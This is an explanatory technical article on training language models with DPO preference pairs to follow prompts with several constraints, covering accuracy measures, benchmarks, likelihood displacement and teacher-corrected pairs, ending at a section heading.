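# Training language models to follow multi-constraint instructions with preference pairs

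## Prompts with several constraints, and how success is measured

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes text in response to a prompt. Besides asking for content, people usually include constraints, which are requirements an answer can meet or miss, such as its length, format, tone or words to avoid. Models often meet some of the constraints in a prompt and miss the rest. Since about 2024, many researchers have tried to improve this by training models on preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which one follows the constraints better.

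Take a prompt that the manager of an apartment building might type:

> Write a notice telling residents that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12. Use at most 80 words. List what people should do beforehand in exactly three bullet points. Do not use the word "inconvenience". Keep the tone friendly, and make sure a ten-year-old could understand it.

Apart from the task, this prompt has five constraints. Three are hard constraints, meaning that a short program can check them, not that they are difficult to meet. The program can count the words and bullet points and search for "inconvenience". The friendly tone and the ten-year-old reader are soft constraints, because checking them takes judgement. A notice could meet all five constraints and still fail at the task by not saying which day the water goes off.

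The verifier is whatever determines whether an answer meets a constraint. It is usually a program for hard constraints and a second language model for soft ones. The model is given the answer and a question such as "Is the tone friendly?", and outputs yes or no.

Both checking programs and judging models make mistakes. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes an email that must end with a fixed sentence. If the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting asterisks make a simple text search miss it, and the program reports a failure where a human reader would see none. The paper therefore reports a strict score and a loose one, which also accepts answers that pass once such formatting, or the first or last line, is removed. Judging models are noisier. In *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three of them scored the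 same answers. Any two judges agreed on 94–96% of verdicts, but about 90% of the items passed, and agreement corrected for chance was only moderate. Changing the judge moved a model's score by about 7 points on average but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

### Two measures that drift apart

Suppose a model answers the water prompt in 74 simple, friendly words with three bullet points, but opens with an apology for "any inconvenience". The response meets four of the five constraints, so it scores 4/5 on per-constraint accuracy but 0 on whole-prompt accuracy, which requires all five.

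For a test with *m* prompts, let *n<sub>i</sub>* be the number of constraints in prompt *i*, and let *s<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if the answer to prompt *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{whole-prompt accuracy}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i}s_{ij}$$

$$\text{per-constraint accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}s_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}n_i}$$

The product in the first formula is 1 only if every factor is 1, so one missed constraint makes the whole prompt count as a failure. The second formula pools all the constraints in the test. *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates the share of constraints met within each prompt and then averages over prompts. If a model meets the only constraint in one prompt and two of the four in another, pooling gives 60% and the *CFBench* method gives 75%.

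If a model meets each constraint with probability *p*, independently of the others, it meets all *n* with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. At *p* = 0.9, that is 59% for five constraints and 35% for ten. To meet all ten 90% of the time, the model would need to meet each one about 99% of the time. Ten is a realistic number, since *LsrIF* (2026) reports that prompts in AgentIF, a test collected from 50 real applications, have 11.9 constraints on average.

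Vasileva (2026) tested the independence assumption in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, using 15 models, 36 kinds of hard constraint and up to twelve constraints per prompt. For each pair of constraints, she measured whether failures occurred together, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that the two always fail together. The mean was 0.067. The connection came mostly from shared features of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on the sentence count.

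Her headline figures need careful interpretation, though. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time, whereas 0.41 to the eighth power is less than 0.1%. The most likely explanation is that her figures average models of different ability. If one model meets 90% of constraints and another meets 10%, their average is 50%, which would predict a 3% chance of meeting five constraints together. The true average is close to 30%, nearly all of it from the stronger model. The power formula is therefore a guide only to individual models, not to averages across them.

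It is less clear whether each constraint also becomes harder to meet when others are added. Vasileva found that per-constraint accuracy started at about 72% for a single constraint and fell by roughly 8% of its value with each one added. Xu and colleagues found that it stayed roughly flat, between 33% and 40%, as they went from one constraint to three, while whole-prompt accuracy fell from 33.4% to 12.5%. They had kept only prompts for which a strong model met every constraint in at least one of eight tries, which may have removed the combinations in which constraints interfere with each other.

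Papers use the term "instruction-level" accuracy for both measures. Zhou and colleagues use it for the per-constraint score, since they call each constraint an instruction. *From Complex to Simple* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the whole-prompt score, because there an instruction is the entire prompt. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in He's sense in the body and in Zhou's sense in the appendix. In Zhou and colleagues' original test, GPT-4 scored 76.9% on whole prompts and 83.6% on single constraints, so a reader who confuses the two measures can see a gap of several points that has nothing to do with training. The "soft satisfaction rate" in *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also has a misleading name, since it covers both hard and soft constraints.

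| Source | Whole-prompt accuracy | Per-constraint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | prompt-level accuracy | instruction-level accuracy |
| Jiang and colleagues | hard satisfaction rate (HSR) | soft satisfaction rate (SSR) |
| Zhang and colleagues | instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) | constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) |
| He and colleagues | instruction-level accuracy | constraint-level accuracy |
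| Xu and colleagues | task-level pass rate | constraint-level pass rate |
| Vasileva | strict CSR | marginal CSR |

### The tests

Research on training with preference pairs relies on a few benchmarks. Three of them contain only hard constraints and use only code to check responses.

IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, drawn from 25 types. The word limit, three bullet points and forbidden word in the water prompt all belong to those types. Multi-IF extends IFEval's prompts to three-turn conversations and several languages. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues introduced IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025). They suspected that developers had trained their models so much on IFEval's 25 types that the score was a poor guide to how well models followed other types. IFBench's 300 prompts use 58 new types,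 with at most two constraints per prompt. Some of the new types are very difficult, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

The other four rely wholly or partly on a judging model. FollowBench, by Jiang and colleagues, has 820 prompts and adds constraints one at a time, up to five. One series asks how the US states got their names, then adds a request for the style of Shakespeare, then one for a touch of humour. Rules check the answers to closed questions, and GPT-4 judges the answers to open ones. CFBench, by Zhang and colleagues, has 1,000 Chinese prompts with an average of 4.24 constraints each, and GPT-4o marks the responses against a checklist.

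*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduces ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 prompts with an average of 4.19 constraints each. The constraints can depend on one another. For example, some prompts ask for steps in a fixed order, and others ask for different things under different conditions. A mix of rules and GPT-4 scores the responses. SysBench has 500 conversations of five turns each. Its constraints are in the system message, the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator writes in advance, and a judging model checks whether the chatbot still follows them as the conversation goes on.

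A model's score on one of these tests is a poor guide to its score on another. Li and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that many training experiments start from, before they trained it further. Its whole-prompt accuracy was 71.2% on a held-out part of IFEval, 50.9% on FollowBench and 26.5% on IFBench.

### Where the best models stand in late 2026

IFEval no longer separates strong models. Pyatkin and colleagues noted in 2025 that many leading models scored above 80% on it, including some with as few as 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Leading models of that time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

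That figure is out of date. In May 2026 Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind IFBench, listed Grok 4.20 at 82.9%, GPT-5.5 at 75.9% and the leading Claude models between 54% and 59%, and wrote that the test had not saturated. A month later Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent benchmarking firm, dropped IFBench from its overall index because of saturation. These judgments are hard to reconcile, given a spread of almost 30 points between well-known models. IFBench may still separate models, but by differences that have little to do with their general strength. The top score has barely changed since May. In late November 2026 Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%. None of the top three models on that page was among the three that had led the firm's overall index in June.

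Models have more room to improve on newer tests. ComplexIF, which Xu and colleagues released in November 2026, spreads one to three of IFBench's constraints over a conversation of four to ten turns and then checks the final answer with code. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%. On a second set of tasks, made up mainly of soft constraints, the models met 90.6% of the individual items but met every item in only 53.0% to 76.5% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on this set, but the setup favored it somewhat, because it had written the tasks, they were kept only if it could solve them, and it was one of the three judges. Letting a model reason at length before answering helped considerably, raising Qwen3.5 27B's score on the code-checked tasks from 22.3% to 37.6%.

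The 14 models did not include the newest flagships. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat later models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, on drafting documents. Its score is a weighted share of the constraints met, so it resembles per-constraint accuracy and makes the models look better than a whole-prompt count would. When each constraint applied to one section of the document, the strongest models averaged around 0.95. When every constraint applied to the whole text, as in the water prompt, no model scored above 0.85, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 averaged about 0.65. The much weaker GPT-5 nano averaged 0.71 on the same tasks, which is a reason not to read the whole-text figures as a ranking of ability. Still, in both tests the best models of 2026 were well short of reliable once several constraints applied to the same answer.

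### From imitation to pairs

The older way to train a model on such prompts is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which gives the model being trained, the student, prompts with good answers and makes it more likely to reproduce those answers word by word. These answers often come from a stronger model, the teacher. A preference pair adds a worse answer. For the water prompt, the chosen answer might be a notice that meets all five constraints, and the rejected answer might be the same notice with "inconvenience" in its first line. Most work on preference pairs uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

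Imitation seemed insufficient because a good answer does not show what makes it good. A good notice for the water prompt omits the word "inconvenience", but it also omits thousands of other words, and nothing in it marks that one omission as important. The notice is far more instructive when paired with one that fails only because it uses that word. SFT does not use the failed notice, and He and colleagues argued in 2024 that this discards a valuable signal. Failed answers are also easy to get, since any model that needs the training produces them. Later results partly support the argument. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1 8B with SFT and with DPO. Whole-prompt accuracy on SysBench rose from 55.9% to 60.8% with SFT and to 66.7% with DPO. On Multi-IF, where they averaged strict and loose versions of both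 measures, SFT lowered the score from 66.6% to 63.2%, while DPO left it unchanged. The comparison is loose because the SFT examples came from GPT-4o-mini, while the answers in the pairs came from Llama itself.

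## What direct preference optimisation does with a pair

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a notice of 80 words, or roughly 100 tokens, that product is tiny, so researchers work with its natural logarithm. A log-probability of −120 for such a notice means its tokens had a typical probability of about 30% each. DPO shifts these log-probabilities.

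### From a reward to a loss

Before DPO, developers usually trained on comparisons in two stages. They fitted a separate reward model to the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers with high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a loss that pursues the same goal in one stage. For a prompt *x*, the goal is to make this quantity as large as possible:

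$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for answer *y*. The second term penalises π for drifting from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over answers sampled from π, and β sets how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, the model could end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

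The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The normalising term *Z*(*x*) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

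$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

On this reading, a language model implies a reward for every answer. Apart from the last term, the reward is β times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the model divided by its probability under the reference model.

The remaining ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that the chosen answer *y<sub>w</sub>* beats the rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>* as σ(*r<sub>w</sub>* − *r<sub>l</sub>*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>). Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 3.7 gives about 98%. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Since both answers respond to the same prompt, both rewards contain the same β log *Z*(*x*), and the subtraction removes it. For answers to two different prompts it would remain. The loss for one pair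 is then

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)$$

where *m* is the margin. Δ<sub>w</sub> is the chosen answer's log-probability under the student, written π<sub>θ</sub> for its current parameters θ, minus its log-probability under the reference model. Δ<sub>l</sub> is the same difference for the rejected answer. Everything in the formula is easy to compute from the two answers.

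### Beta and the gradient weight

Training adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, which the gradient determines:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed expression pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, with equal weight. The factor σ(−*m*) is the gradient weight. At the start, the student and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5. As the margin grows, the weight shrinks towards 0, and training shifts to pairs with smaller margins. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model's text could degenerate. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same logic to a whole dataset, where DPO raises an answer's probability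 if the answer wins more often than the student's implied rewards predict.

β determines how far apart the answers must move before the weight becomes small. Suppose the chosen answer has gained 37 log units relative to the rejected one. At β = 0.1, the margin is 3.7 and the weight is 0.024. At β = 0.01, the margin is 0.37 and the weight is still 0.41, so the pair affects training almost as strongly as it did at the beginning. Both values of β are common in practice.

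In theory, the separation also has a natural stopping point. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that if a share *a* of raters prefers the chosen answer, the ideal relative gain is log(*a*/(1 − *a*))/β. With 90% agreement and β = 0.1, this is about 22 log units. For hard constraints it is infinite, because a program that counts words returns the same result every time, which makes *a* equal to 1. The loss then keeps falling as the answers move apart, and only the fading weight and the end of training limit the separation.

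### A loss that falls along with the chosen answer

Suppose that DPO with β = 0.1 changes the log-probabilities of two notices about the water as follows.

| | Chosen notice | Rejected notice |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (reference model) | −120 | −118 |
| After training | −125 | −160 |
| Change | −5 | −42 |

The margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 42) = 3.7, and the loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.024. But the chosen notice is now about 150 times less likely, since e<sup>5</sup> ≈ 148. The loss would be the same if the chosen notice had gained 18.5 units and the rejected one had lost 18.5. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that both answers can lose probability while their ratio moves in the right direction.

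This happens often in real training. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a model with 410 million parameters on 5,000 pairs from a public set of human preferences. On average, log-probability fell by 11.9 log units for chosen answers and 26.35 for rejected ones, but rose by 5.85 for the answer to which the model already gave the highest probability. The decline can start late. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows the chosen answer's log-probability rising slowly before it falls. Once the decline starts, it tends to continue. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in four passes over the data. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became less likely in every later pass. Over the same period, the model's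 win rate against the version from before this training, with GPT-4 as judge, fell from 51.8% to 34.7%.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called the phenomenon likelihood displacement and asked where the lost probability goes. The displacement is harmless if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, such as other notices that meet all five constraints. They suspected this is often the case in general instruction training, which works well in practice. But the probability can also go to answers with the opposite meaning. When they trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so making the worse refusal less likely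 also made refusals in general less likely.

*Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues that a relative comparison is adequate for tasks like creative writing, where a response only needs to be better than another, but not for tasks with right and wrong answers, where training must make the right answer likely. Following hard constraints is closer to the second kind of task.

### Explanations for the fall

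An early explanation came from Pal and colleagues in 2024, who blamed pairs in which the two answers differ by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues tested this. They selected groups of 512 pairs at five levels of similarity, trained a model on each group separately and recorded how the chosen answers' log-probabilities changed. The number of edits between the answers did not predict the fall. A measure based on the model's internal representations did:

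$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

*H<sub>w</sub>* is the sum, over all positions in the chosen answer, of the vectors from which the model predicts the next token, and *H<sub>l</sub>* is the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is high when the two sums point in a similar direction and the rejected answer's sum is large. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, while in low-scoring groups it rose. If the model represents two answers almost identically, it cannot easily lower the probability of one without lowering that of the other. *ChainPrune* (2026) describes a similar coupling under the name gradient entanglement.

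*MaPPO* (2025) summarises another argument, from Rafailov and others, that the chosen answers must lose probability. The average of log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>) over answers the reference model writes is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. If the training answers are typical of the reference model, their average log-probability must therefore fall as the student changes. But that average covers both chosen and rejected answers, so the chosen ones do not have to fall. They could rise while the rejected ones fall by more, as happened in Razin's low-scoring groups.

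Work from 2025 onwards has concentrated on the effects of pushing down an answer that is already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the result the squeezing effect, and uses it to explain why the probability of chosen answers falls late in training. Suppose that at some point in the rejected notice the model gives one word a probability of 70%, a good alternative 10% and the word actually used there 1%, with the rest spread over thousands of others. Lowering the log-probability of the word used raises every other word's internal score in proportion to its current probability, so the 70% word gains most. A step of size 1 raises that word to about 82% and lowers the good alternative to about 6%, although training did not push the alternative down directly.

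Mouiche and Bahi tested this account by weakening the downward push on rejected answers once their tokens had become very unlikely. The chosen answers gained 1.2 to 1.3 log units, whereas they lost 11.9 with plain DPO. The separation between chosen and rejected answers shrank from 14.45 log units to between 8.5 and 8.9, but unrelated answers lost at most 3.9 units, compared with 27.55 with plain DPO. Even with more SFT beforehand, the chosen answers still fell by 12.2 units. These figures come from a very small model, but Mouiche and Bahi report similar improvements in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

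Pipano and colleagues found a gap in the derivation. The original goal penalises drift over all possible answers, but the same loss follows from a goal that penalises drift only on the answers in the data. Under that weaker goal, if any answer outside the data has a higher reward, the best model gives both training answers at most 37% of their reference probability. Their alternative loss largely stopped the continuous decline and kept the win rate near 51% after four passes, but after one pass it was no better than DPO. The decline is therefore a warning sign in long training runs, but a short run can succeed despite it.

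### Adding an SFT term

The common repair is to add a term that rewards the student for making the chosen answer likely in absolute terms. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

where |*y<sub>w</sub>*| is the number of tokens in the chosen answer and α sets the strength of the added term. The term is ordinary SFT on the chosen answer. Their method, Iterative RPO, has nothing to do with the reverse preference optimisation of Huang and colleagues, which shares the abbreviation.

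In the water example, with 100 tokens and α = 1, the SFT term pushes the chosen notice's log-probability up with a constant strength of 0.01. DPO's upward push is β times the gradient weight, which is 0.05 at the start and 0.0024 once the margin reaches 3.7. DPO's push is therefore stronger early on, but by the end the SFT term is about four times as strong and can counteract a decline in the log-probability that DPO alone would do little to prevent.

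Pang and colleagues tested the SFT term on Llama-2-70B-chat with school-level maths problems. Adding it to DPO made the log-probability of the chosen solutions rise during training instead of fall, and increased the share of test problems solved from 61.8% to 73.1%. Doing SFT first and then plain DPO gave 60.3%, so the term has to be applied during DPO. SFT alone raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones.

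A 2024 paper by He and colleagues on multi-constraint prompts added such a term, and it remains in use. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) found that DPO with the term beat plain DPO on a quite different task. But the term is no substitute for good pairs. In Razin's refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still described the falling probability of chosen answers as a critical issue for methods like DPO.

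### Every token counts, whatever the constraint

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the DPO loss treats all tokens alike. The gradient update pushes up the log-probability of every token in the chosen answer and pushes down that of every token in the rejected one, scaled by a single weight for the pair.

Suppose two notices were written independently, and the rejected one fails only because it contains the word "inconvenience". If it opens with "Hi neighbours" and the chosen one with "Dear residents", training makes the first greeting less likely and the second more likely, though neither greeting affects whether a constraint is met. Over thousands of pairs, such accidental differences should roughly cancel out, unless the greeting is correlated with which notice is chosen. This can happen if, for instance, a stronger model wrote all the chosen notices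 and tends to open with "Dear residents". The trained model then learns the stronger model's style along with the constraint, because the loss does not distinguish between them.

Pairs with nearly identical answers reduce this problem. Before the first word where the two notices differ, every token has the same context and the same probability in both, so the two pushes cancel exactly. After that word the contexts differ, so the pushes no longer cancel completely, even on identical sentences. MuSC, a training method for multi-constraint prompts, instead gives individual tokens different weights.

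Length matters for the same reason. If the chosen notice has 80 tokens and the rejected one has 300, raising the log-probability of every chosen token by 0.1 adds 8 units to the separation, while lowering that of every rejected token by 0.1 adds 30. It is therefore easier to reduce the loss by changing the probability of the longer answer. When the constraint is a maximum word count, the rejected answer is normally the longer one, so a student trained on many such pairs may learn to write briefly even when the prompt sets no limit. Chen and colleagues note that in ordinary preference data the chosen answer is usually longer. The bias there tends to favour long answers, and training on such data could make the student less likely to keep to a word limit.

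Longer rejected answers may also make displacement worse. Razin and colleagues noticed that in pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one. *ChainPrune* reports that a model's reasoning got worse after DPO training on pairs in which the chosen answer was the shorter one.

### Trained models often still rank pairs wrongly

A model trained with DPO often gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. Chen and colleagues measured how often models rank the chosen answer higher, which they called ranking accuracy, and found that it was below 60% for a range of preference-trained models on common datasets. On one dataset, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B both ranked only 42% of pairs correctly, although perfect training could typically have reached 99%. Length explains part of this, because longer answers have lower total probabilities.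 Adjusting for length raised the two models' accuracy to 54% and 53%, still barely better than guessing.

This happens because DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference model, so the loss can be low while the ranking is still wrong. In the water example, the rejected notice started only 2 log units ahead, and the ranking flips once the loss drops below 0.598. If it had started 50 units ahead, the loss would have to fall below 0.007. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, they found that at the lowest validation loss it correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs it had ranked wrongly at the start.

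The student can learn to write better notices while still ranking a particular pair wrongly, giving the bad notice a higher probability than the good one. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and answer quality rose together early in training, but later accuracy kept rising while quality fell.

Two replies to their paper seem to give opposite advice. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, gave less weight to wrongly ranked pairs, reasoning that DPO rarely fixes them. This raised Llama-3-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark with a GPT-4 judge, from 48.2% to 54.7%. Giving such pairs more weight did worse than plain DPO, but that version changed the weights far more drastically, so the comparison is uneven.

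*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep training working on wrongly ranked pairs. Suppose again that the rejected notice starts 50 units ahead, and training reduces its lead by 37. The margin is 3.7 and the gradient weight has fallen to 0.024, yet the rejected notice is still 13 units ahead. Yuan and colleagues treat the reference model as neutral whenever it prefers the rejected answer, which raises the weight in this case to 0.79. In their experiment, the change raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4%, and answers from the resulting model beat those from plain DPO 55.9% of the time. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* also concentrates on wrongly ranked pairs. While a pair is in the wrong order, it adds a penalty on the answer that the reference model itself would give.

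The two replies define a wrong ranking differently, so they conflict less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues reduce the weight of pairs on which the student has moved in the wrong direction since training began. Yuan and colleagues increase the weight of pairs on which the student still gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one, even if it has moved in the right direction. Both groups tested mainly on general chat benchmarks, so their results do not show whether either change helps a model meet more constraints.

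## Pairs made by having a stronger model correct the student's answer

A teacher model can correct a student's failed answer, producing a good answer that closely resembles the bad one. He and colleagues built their pairs this way in 2024, with LLaMA2-13B-Chat as the student and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo as the teacher. Both models are long outdated, and IFEval, the experiment's main test, no longer distinguishes between strong models, but the scores are still useful for comparing training methods.

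### From a failed answer to a set of pairs

He and colleagues started with 1,467 seed prompts, about two thirds from people's conversations with the chatbot Open Assistant and the rest from two public collections of language tasks. They added one to five constraints of the types used in IFEval to each prompt, with 92% of prompts getting three to five. A script removed constraints that contradicted each other. Each constraint type had eight wordings, three taken from the test set and five written by GPT-3.5-turbo. When a constraint required or banned a word, GPT-3.5-turbo first proposed words that an answer might well contain, because a model learns nothing from a ban on a word that nobody would use.

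The student answered each prompt, and IFEval's checking programs identified the constraints it had missed. The teacher then corrected the answer for one missed constraint at a time. Its input for each correction contained the current answer, the constraint to satisfy, and an instruction to change as little as possible, but did not include the original prompt or the other constraints.

For the water prompt, this procedure covers only the three hard constraints. Suppose the student's notice misses all of them.

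| Version | Words (at most 80) | Bullet points (exactly 3) | Contains "inconvenience" | Hard constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's notice | 104 | 4 | yes | 0 |
| After repairing the length | 78 | 4 | yes | 1 |
| After repairing the bullet points | 79 | 3 | yes | 2 |
| After repairing the forbidden word | 83 | 3 | no | 2 |

The last repair replaced "the inconvenience" with "any trouble this may cause you", which added four words and pushed the notice back over the 80-word limit. The repair prompt did not include that limit. Repairing the length last would have avoided the problem here, but cutting a notice to fit can just as easily remove a bullet point.

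He et al. paired the final version with every earlier one and always marked the final version as chosen, so this prompt yields three pairs. The pair with the student's original is sound, because the final notice does better on two constraints and worse on none. The pair with the 79-word version is more doubtful. Each notice misses one constraint, and DPO raises the probability of the 83-word final notice relative to the 79-word one, although the prompt allows only 80 words.

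Each prompt yields one pair for every constraint the student missed. The 1,467 prompts contained 5,574 constraints, and the student missed about 59% of them, so the full set should contain roughly 3,300 pairs.

### Two thirds of the chosen answers still miss something

He and colleagues ran the checking programs on three sets of answers to the same prompts.

| Who wrote the answers | Whole-prompt accuracy | Per-constraint accuracy |
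|---|---|---|
| Student | 6.4% | 41.3% |
| Teacher, answering directly | 21.5% | 62.7% |
| Teacher, correcting the student | 35.0% | 68.3% |

The teacher model produced better answers when it corrected the student's than when it wrote its own from scratch. He et al. argue that a small change in a constraint can require a very different answer, and that correction captures such differences better. A simpler explanation is that the teacher had more help when correcting. Checking programs identified each failure and the teacher got a separate attempt at fixing each one, whereas a direct answer had to meet every constraint on the first try.

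Even after correction, 65% of the answers that DPO treats as good examples missed at least one constraint. Some repairs failed, and others undid something that was already right. The student met 77.3% of the constraints that IFEval classes as content, such as adding a postscript, but the corrected answers met only 68.1%. The teacher repaired only what the student had missed, so its edits must have broken some content constraints that the student had met. For example, a repair that replaces the last sentence can overwrite a postscript. Most other categories improved greatly. When told to avoid commas, only 0.3% of the student's answers did so, compared with 70.9% of the corrected answers.

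To find out how much the faulty examples mattered, He and colleagues kept only the 515 prompts whose corrected answers met every constraint. Training on these with DPO gave a whole-prompt accuracy of 48.6% on IFEval, compared with 48.2% for the full set, which was about three times as large, and 44.6% for 515 prompts picked at random. But the filter also changed the mix of prompts, keeping 60 of the 61 with a single constraint and only 79 of the 428 with five. IFEval's prompts have one to three constraints, so the filtered set resembled the test more closely than the random one did, which may explain part of its advantage.

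### Results on familiar constraints

He et al. compared three ways of using the same prompts: SFT on the teacher's direct answers, SFT on the corrected answers, and DPO on the pairs with an added SFT term. Without the SFT term, the DPO model repeated itself. When asked for a poem of at least 40 sentences with some highlighted phrases, it wrote "highlighted phrase" over and over. Their learning rate may have contributed, since it was 50 times the one Li et al. later used for DPO.

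| Training | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 29.9% | 51.0% |
| SFT on the teacher's direct answers | 34.0% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| SFT on corrected answers | 38.8% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 42.9% | 48.2% | 54.0% |

LLaMA2-13B's whole-prompt accuracy on IFEval rose by 18.3 points in total, with 11.3 from SFT on the teacher's direct answers, 5.0 from switching to corrected answers, and 2.0 from DPO. IFEval has 541 prompts, so 2.0 points is 11 prompts, and the 0.2 points that DPO added for Mistral is one prompt. LLaMA2-7B was the only model that gained at least 4 points from DPO.

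Mistral's average was flat, but the differences between types of constraint were large. After DPO, Mistral avoided commas in only 30% of the cases that required it, compared with 59% after SFT on corrected answers. It met 85% of content constraints after DPO, compared with 72% after SFT.

The strict scoring also makes the gains look larger than they are. On IFEval's more forgiving loose score, LLaMA2-13B rose from 41.2% to 52.1%, or 11 points instead of 18. Much of the difference probably comes from openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", which can break a constraint even if the rest of the answer follows it. Mistral's loose score after DPO was 55.8%, slightly below its 56.2% before any of this training.

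Mistral also had less to gain from this teacher. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 59.0% on IFEval, 29 points more than LLaMA2-13B but only 8 more than Mistral. In 2026, Li and colleagues reused the released pairs and found that newer students also benefit only modestly.

DPO did better than SFT on more demanding prompts. One test had 200 new prompts with familiar types of constraint but new wording and details, such as hash signs instead of asterisks between sections. LLaMA2-13B met every constraint in 9.5% of them before training, 15.0% after SFT on corrected answers and 19.0% after DPO. Another 200 prompts had six or seven constraints each, more than any prompt in the training data. The model met every constraint in 1.0% of these (2 prompts) before training, 5.0% (10) after either kind of SFT and 7.5% (15) after DPO. OpenChat-13B, an open model without this training, reached 7.3%. Per-constraint accuracy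 is more reliable here because it is based on at least 1,200 constraints. It rose from 40.2% to 49.5% with SFT on corrected answers and to 53.1% with DPO.

### Results on unfamiliar constraints

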